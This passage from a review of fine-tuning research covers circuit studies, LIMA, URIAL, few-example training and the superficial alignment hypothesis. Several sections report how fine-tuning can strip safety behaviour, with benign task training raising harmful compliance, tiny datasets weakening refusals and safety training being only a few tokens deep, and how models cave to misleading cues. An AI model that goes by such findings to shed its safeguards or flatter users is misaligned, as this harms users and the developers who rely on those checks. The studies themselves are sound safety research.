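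The percentages are also noisy. Nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each was measured on only 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% after 30 steps is seven stories versus five. The training curves are firmer evidence. The fine-tuned models' error on twist stories fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes also recovered almost as much information about twists from the fine-tuned models as from the original one, though recognising a twist is easier than writing one.

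### Limits of the small models

A wrapper was the easiest solution in the counting experiment because the model already knew how to count a's, and "count the a's and add one" solved every fine-tuning example that followed the shortcut. Real fine-tuning data may contain shortcuts too, but they may not be as simple, and they may not build on a single existing capability. A 3-million-parameter model with five kinds of task also has far fewer capabilities that could interfere with each other than a large language model does.

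A second limitation is that the wrapper result applies only to fine-tuning at low learning rates. Jain and colleagues chose rates well below those of pretraining, which they describe as common in practice. When they used higher rates, fine-tuning changed the underlying computation in several conditions. They infer that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training a model for something unrelated, a possibility that other groups were already testing in large models.

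### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Researchers who study real models can rarely afford to pretrain a large model twice, with and without some skill, so they look for the circuit that performs a task and check whether it is still present after fine-tuning. A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. These are usually MLP blocks and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

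Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. A prompt listed seven boxes and their contents, as in "The apple is in box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". The team compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. In the base model they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, out of 1,024. They then switched off all the other heads in each model, by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured how often the model still named the right object:

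| Model | Fine-tuning | All heads | The 72 heads only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. Prakash and colleagues report that the base model's circuit recovers 88 to 97% of the fine-tuned models' performance, but most of that performance was there before fine-tuning. The 72 heads alone account for 7 of the 16 points Goat-7B gained, and for 6 points of FLoat-7B's gain. The rest of the gain depends on other heads. The full circuits in both arithmetic models had grown to 175 heads, roughly the original set plus a hundred more.

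The additional heads seem to do the same work as the old ones. In all four models, one group of heads gathers information where the text first mentions the box. Other groups determine the position of the object's name and pass that position to the end of the prompt. The last group, the value fetchers, attends to that position and copies the name. Prakash and colleagues tested these roles by inserting activations from prompts that differed in one respect, such as the position of the object. Each group had the same role before and after fine-tuning.

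They also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B as it processed the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs made Llama-7B perform as well as the fine-tuned models, but those outputs already contain the answer. Copying the position information was a more informative test, and it also improved Llama-7B substantially. The base model's own value fetchers could evidently use the better positions, so the base and fine-tuned models must represent positions in much the same way.

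Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, copied activations in the opposite direction, from base models into a middle layer of their fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models produced fluent text and returned to the base model's behaviour. This complicates the idea of a wrapper in the late layers, since the fine-tuned late layers were still running and should have applied it. Sharma and Trivedi caution that the result doesn't show that the whole change is in the earlier layers. The later layers may contain part of it but be unable to act on the base model's activations.

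### When the base model does badly

Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models. Llama-7B could also already do that task, entity tracking, fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks on which the base models did poorly, such as finding least common multiples. They tracked the circuits through fine-tuning in models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters. The circuits' components stayed largely the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as fast as the components did, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the connections into new circuits rather than only strengthening old ones.

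The measure itself produces part of this contrast, because a connection can change while the components at both ends stay in the circuit. Finding the same components before and after fine-tuning is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model still solves the task the same way. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and disabled them one at a time. With Wang and colleagues' extraction method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling a different task's circuit. Many components, especially MLP blocks, seem to matter for almost everything a model does, so they would appear in the circuit before and after fine-tuning even if the method for solving the task had changed. This problem affects Prakash and colleagues' result less because they tested what each group of heads does,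 but they left every MLP block switched on, so they may have missed changes there.

Other studies found larger changes. *Navigating by Old Maps*, for example, reports that circuits in Mistral-7B shifted substantially during fine-tuning. The type of training also matters. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reorganised attention heads broadly, while reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit at peak performance on the new task.

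### Old heads in a new format

*Many Biases, One Circuit*, the study of models that switch from correct to wrong answers when given misleading cues, provides clearer evidence that fine-tuning can activate existing mechanisms. Most of the base models it tested already switched answers this way when the questions were in plain text. In a chat format, most of them could hardly answer the questions, so they gave few correct answers that a cue could change. Comparing base and fine-tuned models only in that format makes it look as if fine-tuning created the behavior.

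The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. In chat format, the model then caved to such cues more than before, and at least as much as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. The researchers had identified eight attention heads in a different fine-tuned version of Llama. Resetting these heads to their outputs without the cue undid 54 to 73% of the switches to a wrong answer, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

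Copying the base model's query and output weights for the important attention heads into a fully fine-tuned model hardly changed how often it caved. These weights help determine what a head attends to and what it passes on. The difference between the two models must therefore be mostly elsewhere, for instance in the activations that reach the heads.

In one case of amplification, a final round of reinforcement learning made the cues more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. For cues that suggested an answer, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the models from before and after that round. Each model then moved 61 to 73% of the way towards the other's sensitivity to the cue. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

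### An inherited route in a security classifier

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) examines Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to computer security. The model had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, were malicious. Fetterman paired malicious and harmless scripts that contained the same suspicious commands, so that the model couldn't succeed by spotting those commands alone.

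Much of the decision depended on a path from one attention head in the first layer to three heads in layer 12. Patching this path reduced the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 1.10 and reversed the decision for 87 of 293 pairs. In the remaining pairs, other parts of the network contributed enough to keep the decision the same.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general-purpose model, used the same head in the first layer and the same later layer, but a different head in that layer had the most influence. Its decision also depended on more heads. On 74 pairs, Fetterman compared how many decisions changed after patching progressively stronger or broader sets of heads:

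| Heads patched | Foundation-Sec | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest route | 24 | 11 |
| Stronger route | about 25 | 18 |
| Broad set of heads | about 25 | 36 |

In Foundation-Sec, the smallest route had nearly the full effect. Security training apparently concentrated an existing route in fewer heads. It also strengthened the association between the full names of certain commands and a malicious verdict, which Fetterman attributes to changes in the MLP blocks. Accuracy on the same 74 pairs rose from 95.3% to 100%, mainly because the model flagged fewer harmless scripts as malicious.

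Foundation-Sec's training was heavier than light fine-tuning, since it included further pretraining on security texts as well as instruction tuning. If the route survived that, a few hundred examples would probably not have erased it. But the comparison doesn't quite establish that Foundation-Sec inherited the route, because Foundation-Sec was not trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models were trained from the same base model, which is the most likely source of the shared route, but only a test of that base model could confirm this.

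## How few examples can change a default

If fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that a model already has, it should not need many examples. In early 2023, instruction-tuning sets often contained millions of examples, but *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange network, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 examples themselves.

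"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a training set designed to have varied prompts but answers in a uniform style. The researchers spread their Stack Exchange sample across many subject areas so that the most popular ones would not dominate. They kept highly rated answers of moderate length and dropped any that used the first person or referred to other answers. In the answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

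Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright in 57% of comparisons. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, after considerable contact with the colleagues who wrote the training prompts.

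Those four competitors are long out of date. The comparison with the fifth, a version of Alpaca, remains more useful because that model was fine-tuned from the same base model as LIMA, using 52,000 automatically generated examples. People generally preferred LIMA's answers.

Further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggest why a few examples can be enough. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality and style raised the model's average helpfulness score, as judged by ChatGPT, by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on filtered Stack Exchange examples also produced a higher score than training on the same number from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, though the two sources differ in other ways. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples made no clear difference to the score.

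A few added examples could fix a specific weakness. LIMA's training set had no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model often lost track of longer ones. After the team added 30 longer conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, though the test covered only ten conversations. Six examples with unusual formatting requirements similarly enabled LIMA to write a structured marketing plan, although none of the six was a marketing plan.

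### Why consistency matters

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training data. If 70% of the examples answer in full paragraphs and 30% in a single line, the model will tend towards the same split. If all the examples share a form, they all push the model towards it, while topic-specific pushes differ between examples and partly cancel out. Varied prompts keep the model from tying the form to one kind of prompt. A model trained only on "how to" questions might learn to answer helpfully only when a prompt begins with those words.

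A small set of examples can change a default only if the desired answer is one the model might plausibly have given already. The examples then only have to pick out one of several available styles, which takes little information. To teach Hungarian to a model that knew none, the examples would also have to supply the vocabulary and grammar. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training a chat assistant consists almost entirely of selecting a style, an idea they call the superficial alignment hypothesis.

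As training went on, LIMA became worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, while ChatGPT gave LIMA's own answers higher ratings. These trends are compatible because a model that strongly favours one way of answering will give a low probability to good answers written in other ways.

Good fine-tuning examples need not be correct. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) trained models on another model's reasoning about programming problems and found that whether the training outputs were correct made no difference to the results. The models presumably learned the form of the reasoning more than the particular solutions.

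### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked directly at what chat training changes. They had a tuned model write an answer with greedy decoding. At each position they gave the base model the same prompt and the same answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token stood in the base model's ranking. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, over 1,000 prompts, the averages were:

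| Rank in the base model's list | Lin and colleagues' term | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unshifted | 77.7% |
| 2 or 3 | marginal | 14.5% |
| 4 or lower | shifted | 7.8% |

They reported that 5 to 7% of tokens shifted in three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, slightly less than these averages imply. The shifted tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Remember". "To" was also common, and Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector favoured it too. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. For instance, in an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model's first choice for the breed's name was also "Chihuahua".

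The 77.7% somewhat overstates how alike the models are. Many tokens finish a word or a stock phrase, and any two competent models would agree on them. The base model also receives the tuned model's text before each token, so it only has to continue an answer already in the right style. On its own, it would hardly ever produce that answer. A 250-token answer with 7.8% shifted tokens contains about 20 of them, and if the base model gave each a probability of 10%, it would pick all 20 about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

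### Three examples in the prompt

If the base model mainly needs a push towards the right style, a prompt might provide it. Lin and colleagues wrote one, called URIAL, that consists of general instructions and three example exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers engage with the question, list their points and end with a friendly summary. OpenAI models scored the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

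| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Style accounted for much of the gain. Ordinary question-and-answer examples in a plain style took Llama-2-7B only to 3.18.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the URIAL prompt on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations scored from 1 to 10. Tuned models usually scored higher than base models given the prompt, especially on the follow-up question. With URIAL, base GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first replies and 5.04 on second replies, while tuned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both.

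Zhao and colleagues also found that the decoding settings accounted for part of URIAL's performance. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.6 on first replies, compared with 7.0 with URIAL. Its tuned version scored about the same whatever the settings. Fine-tuning had evidently made good answers probable enough that random sampling still produced them, whereas the base model needed greedy decoding to avoid poor tokens.

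The fairest comparison uses the same examples for prompting and fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues did with between 3 and 4,000 examples. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first replies. On second replies, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models scored below the base model given no examples, apparently because they copied the examples' one-exchange format too closely. Rewriting the three URIAL examples as two-part conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score from 5.3 to 6.4.

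Prompting also falls further behind in small models and in languages other than English, according to *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025). But when *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* combined examples with rough hints about an answer's content, base models' answers were as similar to tuned models' answers as those were to each other. Because the hints supplied some of the content, this is weaker evidence than the same result from a prompt that only set the style would be.

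### Why the opening carries the rest

Lin and colleagues measured the largest differences at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and by the end of an answer the base model often gave that choice a probability close to 1. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training also mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's output.

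Early tokens matter because the model rereads its own text at every step. In pretraining it saw countless documents that continued in the manner in which they began, so a text that opens with "Here are some" will probably become a list. Suppose a base model begins a question's continuation with an answer 10% of the time, and otherwise drifts into something else, such as more questions. Suppose also that the result is good 80% of the time after the first kind of opening and 2% of the time after the second. Then the chance of a good result is

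0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.098

If training raises the share of answer-like openings to 95% and changes nothing else, the chance becomes

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.761

The model seems transformed, although its ability to continue from either opening is exactly what it was.

Some of the change comes after the start of an answer. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The next-token probabilities were practically unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. On average, the differences were largest at the beginning and rose slightly again at the end, but in individual answers they were scattered throughout.

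The team then generated answers with the base model, but took the next token from a trained version wherever their predictions clearly differed. With the more lightly changed version, an average of 38 replacements per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. With the more heavily changed version, accuracy reached 44% with 280 replacements. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of replacements, so no single opening word was decisive. Most of the trained models' preferred tokens were already among the base model's top three.

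This doesn't quite prove that the base model could have solved the problems, because the trained model's token choices could in principle have conveyed the answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only 10 bits to specify, and 38 choices among three tokens can convey up to 60 bits. The trained model probably didn't convey the answers directly, since the two models mostly chose the same numbers and operators and differed more on connecting words and terms of reasoning.

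Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. The changes occurred across the whole answer, though again most strongly near the start. Lin and colleagues' low figures for supervised models don't contradict this, because they counted changes in rank, and a token can become much more probable without changing rank.

### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 reasoning traces, which are solutions written out by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models learned to write more like DeepSeek R1 and got better at predicting unseen traces, but their reasoning performance improved little or got worse.

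The larger model's greater initial skill is a more likely explanation for the difference than its larger number of trainable parameters. A rank-1 LoRA with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also gave the 32-billion-parameter model substantial gains.

Twenty-nine examples can still contain a lot of text. If each trace ran to 10,000 tokens, the 29 would total 290,000 tokens, more than a third the size of LIMA's set.

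### One question without an answer

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a single question to change when a model abstains, or declines to answer because a question lacks necessary information. Their question asked for the price of a payphone call but left out the initial rate.

Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, produced reasoning that identified the gap in nearly four out of five unanswerable test questions, but in 43% of those cases it still gave an unsupported answer. The behaviour Li and Gu wanted was therefore already common.

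Their method used two copies of the model. The teacher, whose weights stayed fixed, had two extra sentences in its prompt, which instructed it to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise to abstain. The student saw only the question. In each of ten training steps, the student wrote 32 attempts, and the update moved its probabilities at every token towards the teacher's. Nobody supplied an answer or labelled the question as unanswerable. These are Qwen3-4B's results on 744 test questions in mathematics, history and science:

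| Training | Overall success | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones | Wrongly abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| None, with the teacher's instruction | 81.9% | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| 1,125 mixed questions | 82.8% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| 679 unanswerable questions | 86.0% | 89.1% | 83.4% | 1.2% |
| One unanswerable question | 86.6% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

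Training on the single question worked better than training on the mixed set of 1,125 because about two fifths of the mixed set was answerable. The student and teacher already agreed on those questions, so there was little to learn from them. The single question's lead over the unanswerable questions alone was only 0.6 points, or about four test questions. The model trained on the single question also abstained on some questions it could have answered, and it got fewer answerable questions right.

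The gain from training on this question depended on its missing information. When Li and Gu restored the initial rate and trained on the otherwise identical question, overall success was 66.1%, no better than before training. Training on two other answerable questions gave success rates of 69.1% and 74.3%, so a question with nothing missing can have some effect. Success averaged 80.7% after training on five short scenarios that lacked information but contained no mathematics.

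The model could apparently detect gaps before training. Probes fitted to the original model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, and they worked almost equally well on the trained model. After training, the share of cases in which the model detected a gap but answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

### Examples, steps and samples

"One example" can describe very different amounts of training:

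| Experiment | Distinct examples | Updates | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMA | 1,000 | about 160 to 310 | each fixed answer 5 to 10 times |
| Li and Gu, mixed set | 1,120 of 1,125 | 35 | 1,120 attempts by the model |
| Li and Gu, one question | 1 | 10 | 320 attempts by the model |

Each attempt in the last row is a different text, and the teacher's probabilities provide a target for every token in it. On unanswerable test questions, Qwen3-4B wrote about 4,500 tokens per attempt before training and 2,100 after. If its attempts at the payphone question were of similar length, the 320 attempts contained roughly 0.7 to 1.4 million tokens, about as much text as LIMA's thousand examples, or more.

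*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) studied the same kind of training, in which a student learns from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own text. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the researchers grouped the situations that arise partway through answers into clusters. Attempts at one question had reached 65.9% of these clusters by step 100 and 71.5% by step 300. Each update also closed a smaller share of the remaining gap to the teacher as training went on, and this decline followed the same pattern with one question as with 17,000. A single prompt can thus expose a model to much of the variety that a large set would.

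Reinforcement learning on one problem usually takes longer than supervised fine-tuning on one example, because a reward for a correct final answer provides much less information than a target for every token. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) improved mathematical accuracy this way, but Li and Gu note that it required hundreds to thousands of steps and a known correct answer. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem could also improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

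### Small safety sets

Fine-tuning a chat model on an ordinary task can make it comply with more harmful requests, and a small amount of safety data can offset this. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to summarise conversations, which raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 1.5% to 30.9%. Ten passes over one example of a refusal then reduced the share to zero without changing the model's summarising score. For a Mistral model, the same steps raised the share from 23.6% to 45.2% and then lowered it to 18.5%. An optimisation procedure picked the refusal example from 256 candidates, so the method depends on more data than that one example. Very small training sets can also weaken a model's refusals.

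Which examples a developer adds can matter more than how many. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, mixed one safety example into every hundred task examples, or 70 to 100 per task, and averaged the results over seven tasks. These are the percentages of harmful requests that each model complied with:

| Safety examples added | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
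| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random, from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Selected, from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| Random, from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Selected, from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Aegis and BeaverTails are both public safety datasets, but adding a random sample from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than task training alone, and two of them much less safe. *DataRx* attributes this to noisy examples. Its selection method keeps only refusals of harmful requests and gives priority to those where the model's own response looks least like a refusal internally, because examples the model already handles well add little. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, so the safest result is not necessarily the best.

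### What decides the count

Larger models usually need fewer examples. This was the main finding with the 29 reasoning traces, and Li and Gu found the same pattern. Qwen3-8B improved from 68.0% to 87.4% after ten updates on one question. Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 80.4% after four updates, then fell to 73.1%, below the 75.4% it reached with the mixed set.

Size probably matters mostly because larger models already do more of what the training asks for. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, so it depends heavily on a behaviour's starting probability. A behaviour with a 5% probability appears about once in 20 attempts, while one with a one-in-a-million probability takes a million attempts on average. Training a model to imitate a copy of itself that has been given an extra instruction has a similar limit. Li and Gu trained on two questions for which the instruction hardly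 changed the model's probabilities, and success stayed close to its original level.

Supervised examples avoid the wait, because they show the model the answer directly. For them, the level of reliability demanded can matter more than the starting point. Consider a model with two possible answers, and training that adjusts their logits directly in steps proportional to the error. If s is the log-odds of the desired answer, the training needed to get from s₁ to s₂ is proportional to

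(s₂ + exp(s₂)) − (s₁ + exp(s₁))

| Change in probability | Relative amount of training |
| --- | --- |
| 5% to 50% | 1 |
| One in a million to 50% | 3.8 |
| 50% to 99% | 26 |

The last stretch of training takes so long because the updates shrink along with the model's error. Common training algorithms shorten this stretch by rescaling their steps, and the weights in a real model affect many answers at once. Still, the early updates often produce most of the change. In Li and Gu's experiment, the first two of the ten updates accounted for 72% of the total reduction in answers that ignored a gap the model had noticed.

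## Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already has, which researchers call elicitation, or add one it lacked, which they call teaching. Both can raise a test score from near zero to the same level, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know what other people could get a released model to do, because elicitation may take only a handful of examples, while teaching usually takes far more data. Several groups have therefore tried to infer whether fine-tuning had elicited or taught an ability by measuring how much training it took.

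### The superficial alignment hypothesis

After training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. "Alignment" here means only training a model to behave as a helpful assistant.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) divides the hypothesis into three claims: that knowledge comes from pretraining, that later training changes style and not capabilities, and that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance. One of these claims can be false while another is true. For example, a model might gain no new ability from fine-tuning but still need ten thousand examples to use an existing one reliably.

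### Gains beyond the first hundred examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100 to 10,000 examples. The tasks were mathematics, coding, following instructions, and multi-hop questions, which take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 10, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.26. A power law can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but within the tested range accuracy kept rising after the first few hundred examples.

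They also used GPT-4o to sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. They support this by reporting that Llama-3-8B's total mistakes in mathematics tracked its reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) more closely than its formatting errors (0.93). That difference means little with only four training set sizes, so the separate error counts are better evidence.

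In another experiment, researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task. GPT-4o then compared the answers.

| | Accuracy after LIMA's examples | Accuracy after task examples | Judge preferred the LIMA-trained model | Judge preferred the task-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
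| SubQA (multi-hop questions) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which relied heavily on preference ratings, though many of those ratings came from people.

The continuing gains show that 100 examples are not enough, but not that the other 9,900 taught the model anything new. Every model trained for three passes over its data, so a set 100 times larger also meant about 100 times as much training. A mathematics test also contains many problems, which a base model solves with widely varying probabilities. Training that only made the model's existing good reasoning more probable would make these problems reliably solvable one after another, so accuracy would still climb gradually.

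Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about knowledge with 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. A copy of the model first trained on multi-hop questions learned and used these new facts better than the base model did. This contradicts the strictest version of the hypothesis, that all knowledge comes from pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues had written only that it comes "almost entirely" from there. Before either model saw the new facts, the base model answered 8% of the direct questions about the events correctly and the copy 32%, although the copy's extra training contained nothing from after the cutoff. The 24-point difference must come from better guessing, or from facts the base model had somehow picked up but did not produce.

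### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked at where in the network a change has to happen. A model computes its logits by multiplying the final activations h by an output matrix W. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of the base model and trained only an addition to this matrix, ΔW, so that the new logits

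(W + ΔW)h

gave nearly the same probabilities as the chat version of the same model. The chat model's own probabilities served as the training target, to avoid bringing in information from anywhere else. The new matrix can favour some tokens over others, given what h contains. It cannot change how the earlier layers gather and combine information from the text. Chen and colleagues call whatever this method captures superficial knowledge.

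| | Base model | Only output layer retrained | Chat version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, correct, Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, correct, Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, harmful responses, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench, harmful responses, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

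Retraining the output layer reproduced all of the safety improvement. Across the two models, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common falsehoods.

In one of their examples, a customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find", worked through the items and correctly got $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat version gave the right total, $694. Where the chat version wrote the 6, the base model's most likely output was an 8. The new output layer supplied the step-by-step layout, which was enough to fix the multiplication but not the addition.

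The base and chat models differed most over the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there. It removed a smaller share of the difference in later tokens.

"Superficial" may not be the right word for changes in the last layer, because they can involve far more parameters than changes deeper in the network. Llama-2-7B's output matrix has about 131 million entries, a thousand times as many as the bias vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained in Llama-3.1-8B. Those vectors act in every layer, and training them recovered most of the gain from full training on competition mathematics.

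### Counting an adaptation in bits

Examples, parameters and prompts are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all into bits. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it has access to the model's weights:

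C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks would need a very long program to reach a target score without a model, but only a short one with a pretrained model.

The programs are Python scripts, and their length includes everything except standard software libraries: the script, any examples or prompt it contains, and any adapter, at 16 bits per parameter for ordinary LoRA. The model itself compresses the text, using log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which it assigns probability p. A token with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. Examples to which the model already assigns high probability therefore add little to the length.

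Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three kinds of program. The first contained a prompt, the second contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and the third contained a finished adapter. Prompts did best in the shortest programs, training examples in medium-length ones and adapters in the longest.

Without any adaptation, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, took Olmo3-32B, an open model taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining, to 72.2%. If this was one of the prompting programs, whose scripts account for 3,704 bits, the prompt itself needed only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

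Raising Olmo3-32B's score further, from 72.2% to 78.4%, took a 151-kilobyte program, nearly 280 times as long as the earlier one, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Pretraining was essential, since the best program for a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version.

Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of following instructions. After post-training, the later training done by the model's own developers, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes had little effect on either score. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, post-training also raised the best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

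The weights now contained the information that someone previously had to supply through examples or an adapter, which is close to what it means for a behaviour to become the default. Part of the collapse may have a simpler cause, though, because both models' post-training included training data for these two benchmarks.

### What the short programs leave open

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by noting that their own definition includes a target score. A short program may take a model to 72% even if reaching 95% requires a far longer one, so slow gains at high scores don't rule out quick early gains. This seems right, but it gives up one of the hypothesis's original claims, that a few examples are enough for a model to reach its best performance. The new version doesn't specify how short a program or how high a score would count as "superficial", because Vergara-Browne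 and colleagues found no principled threshold.

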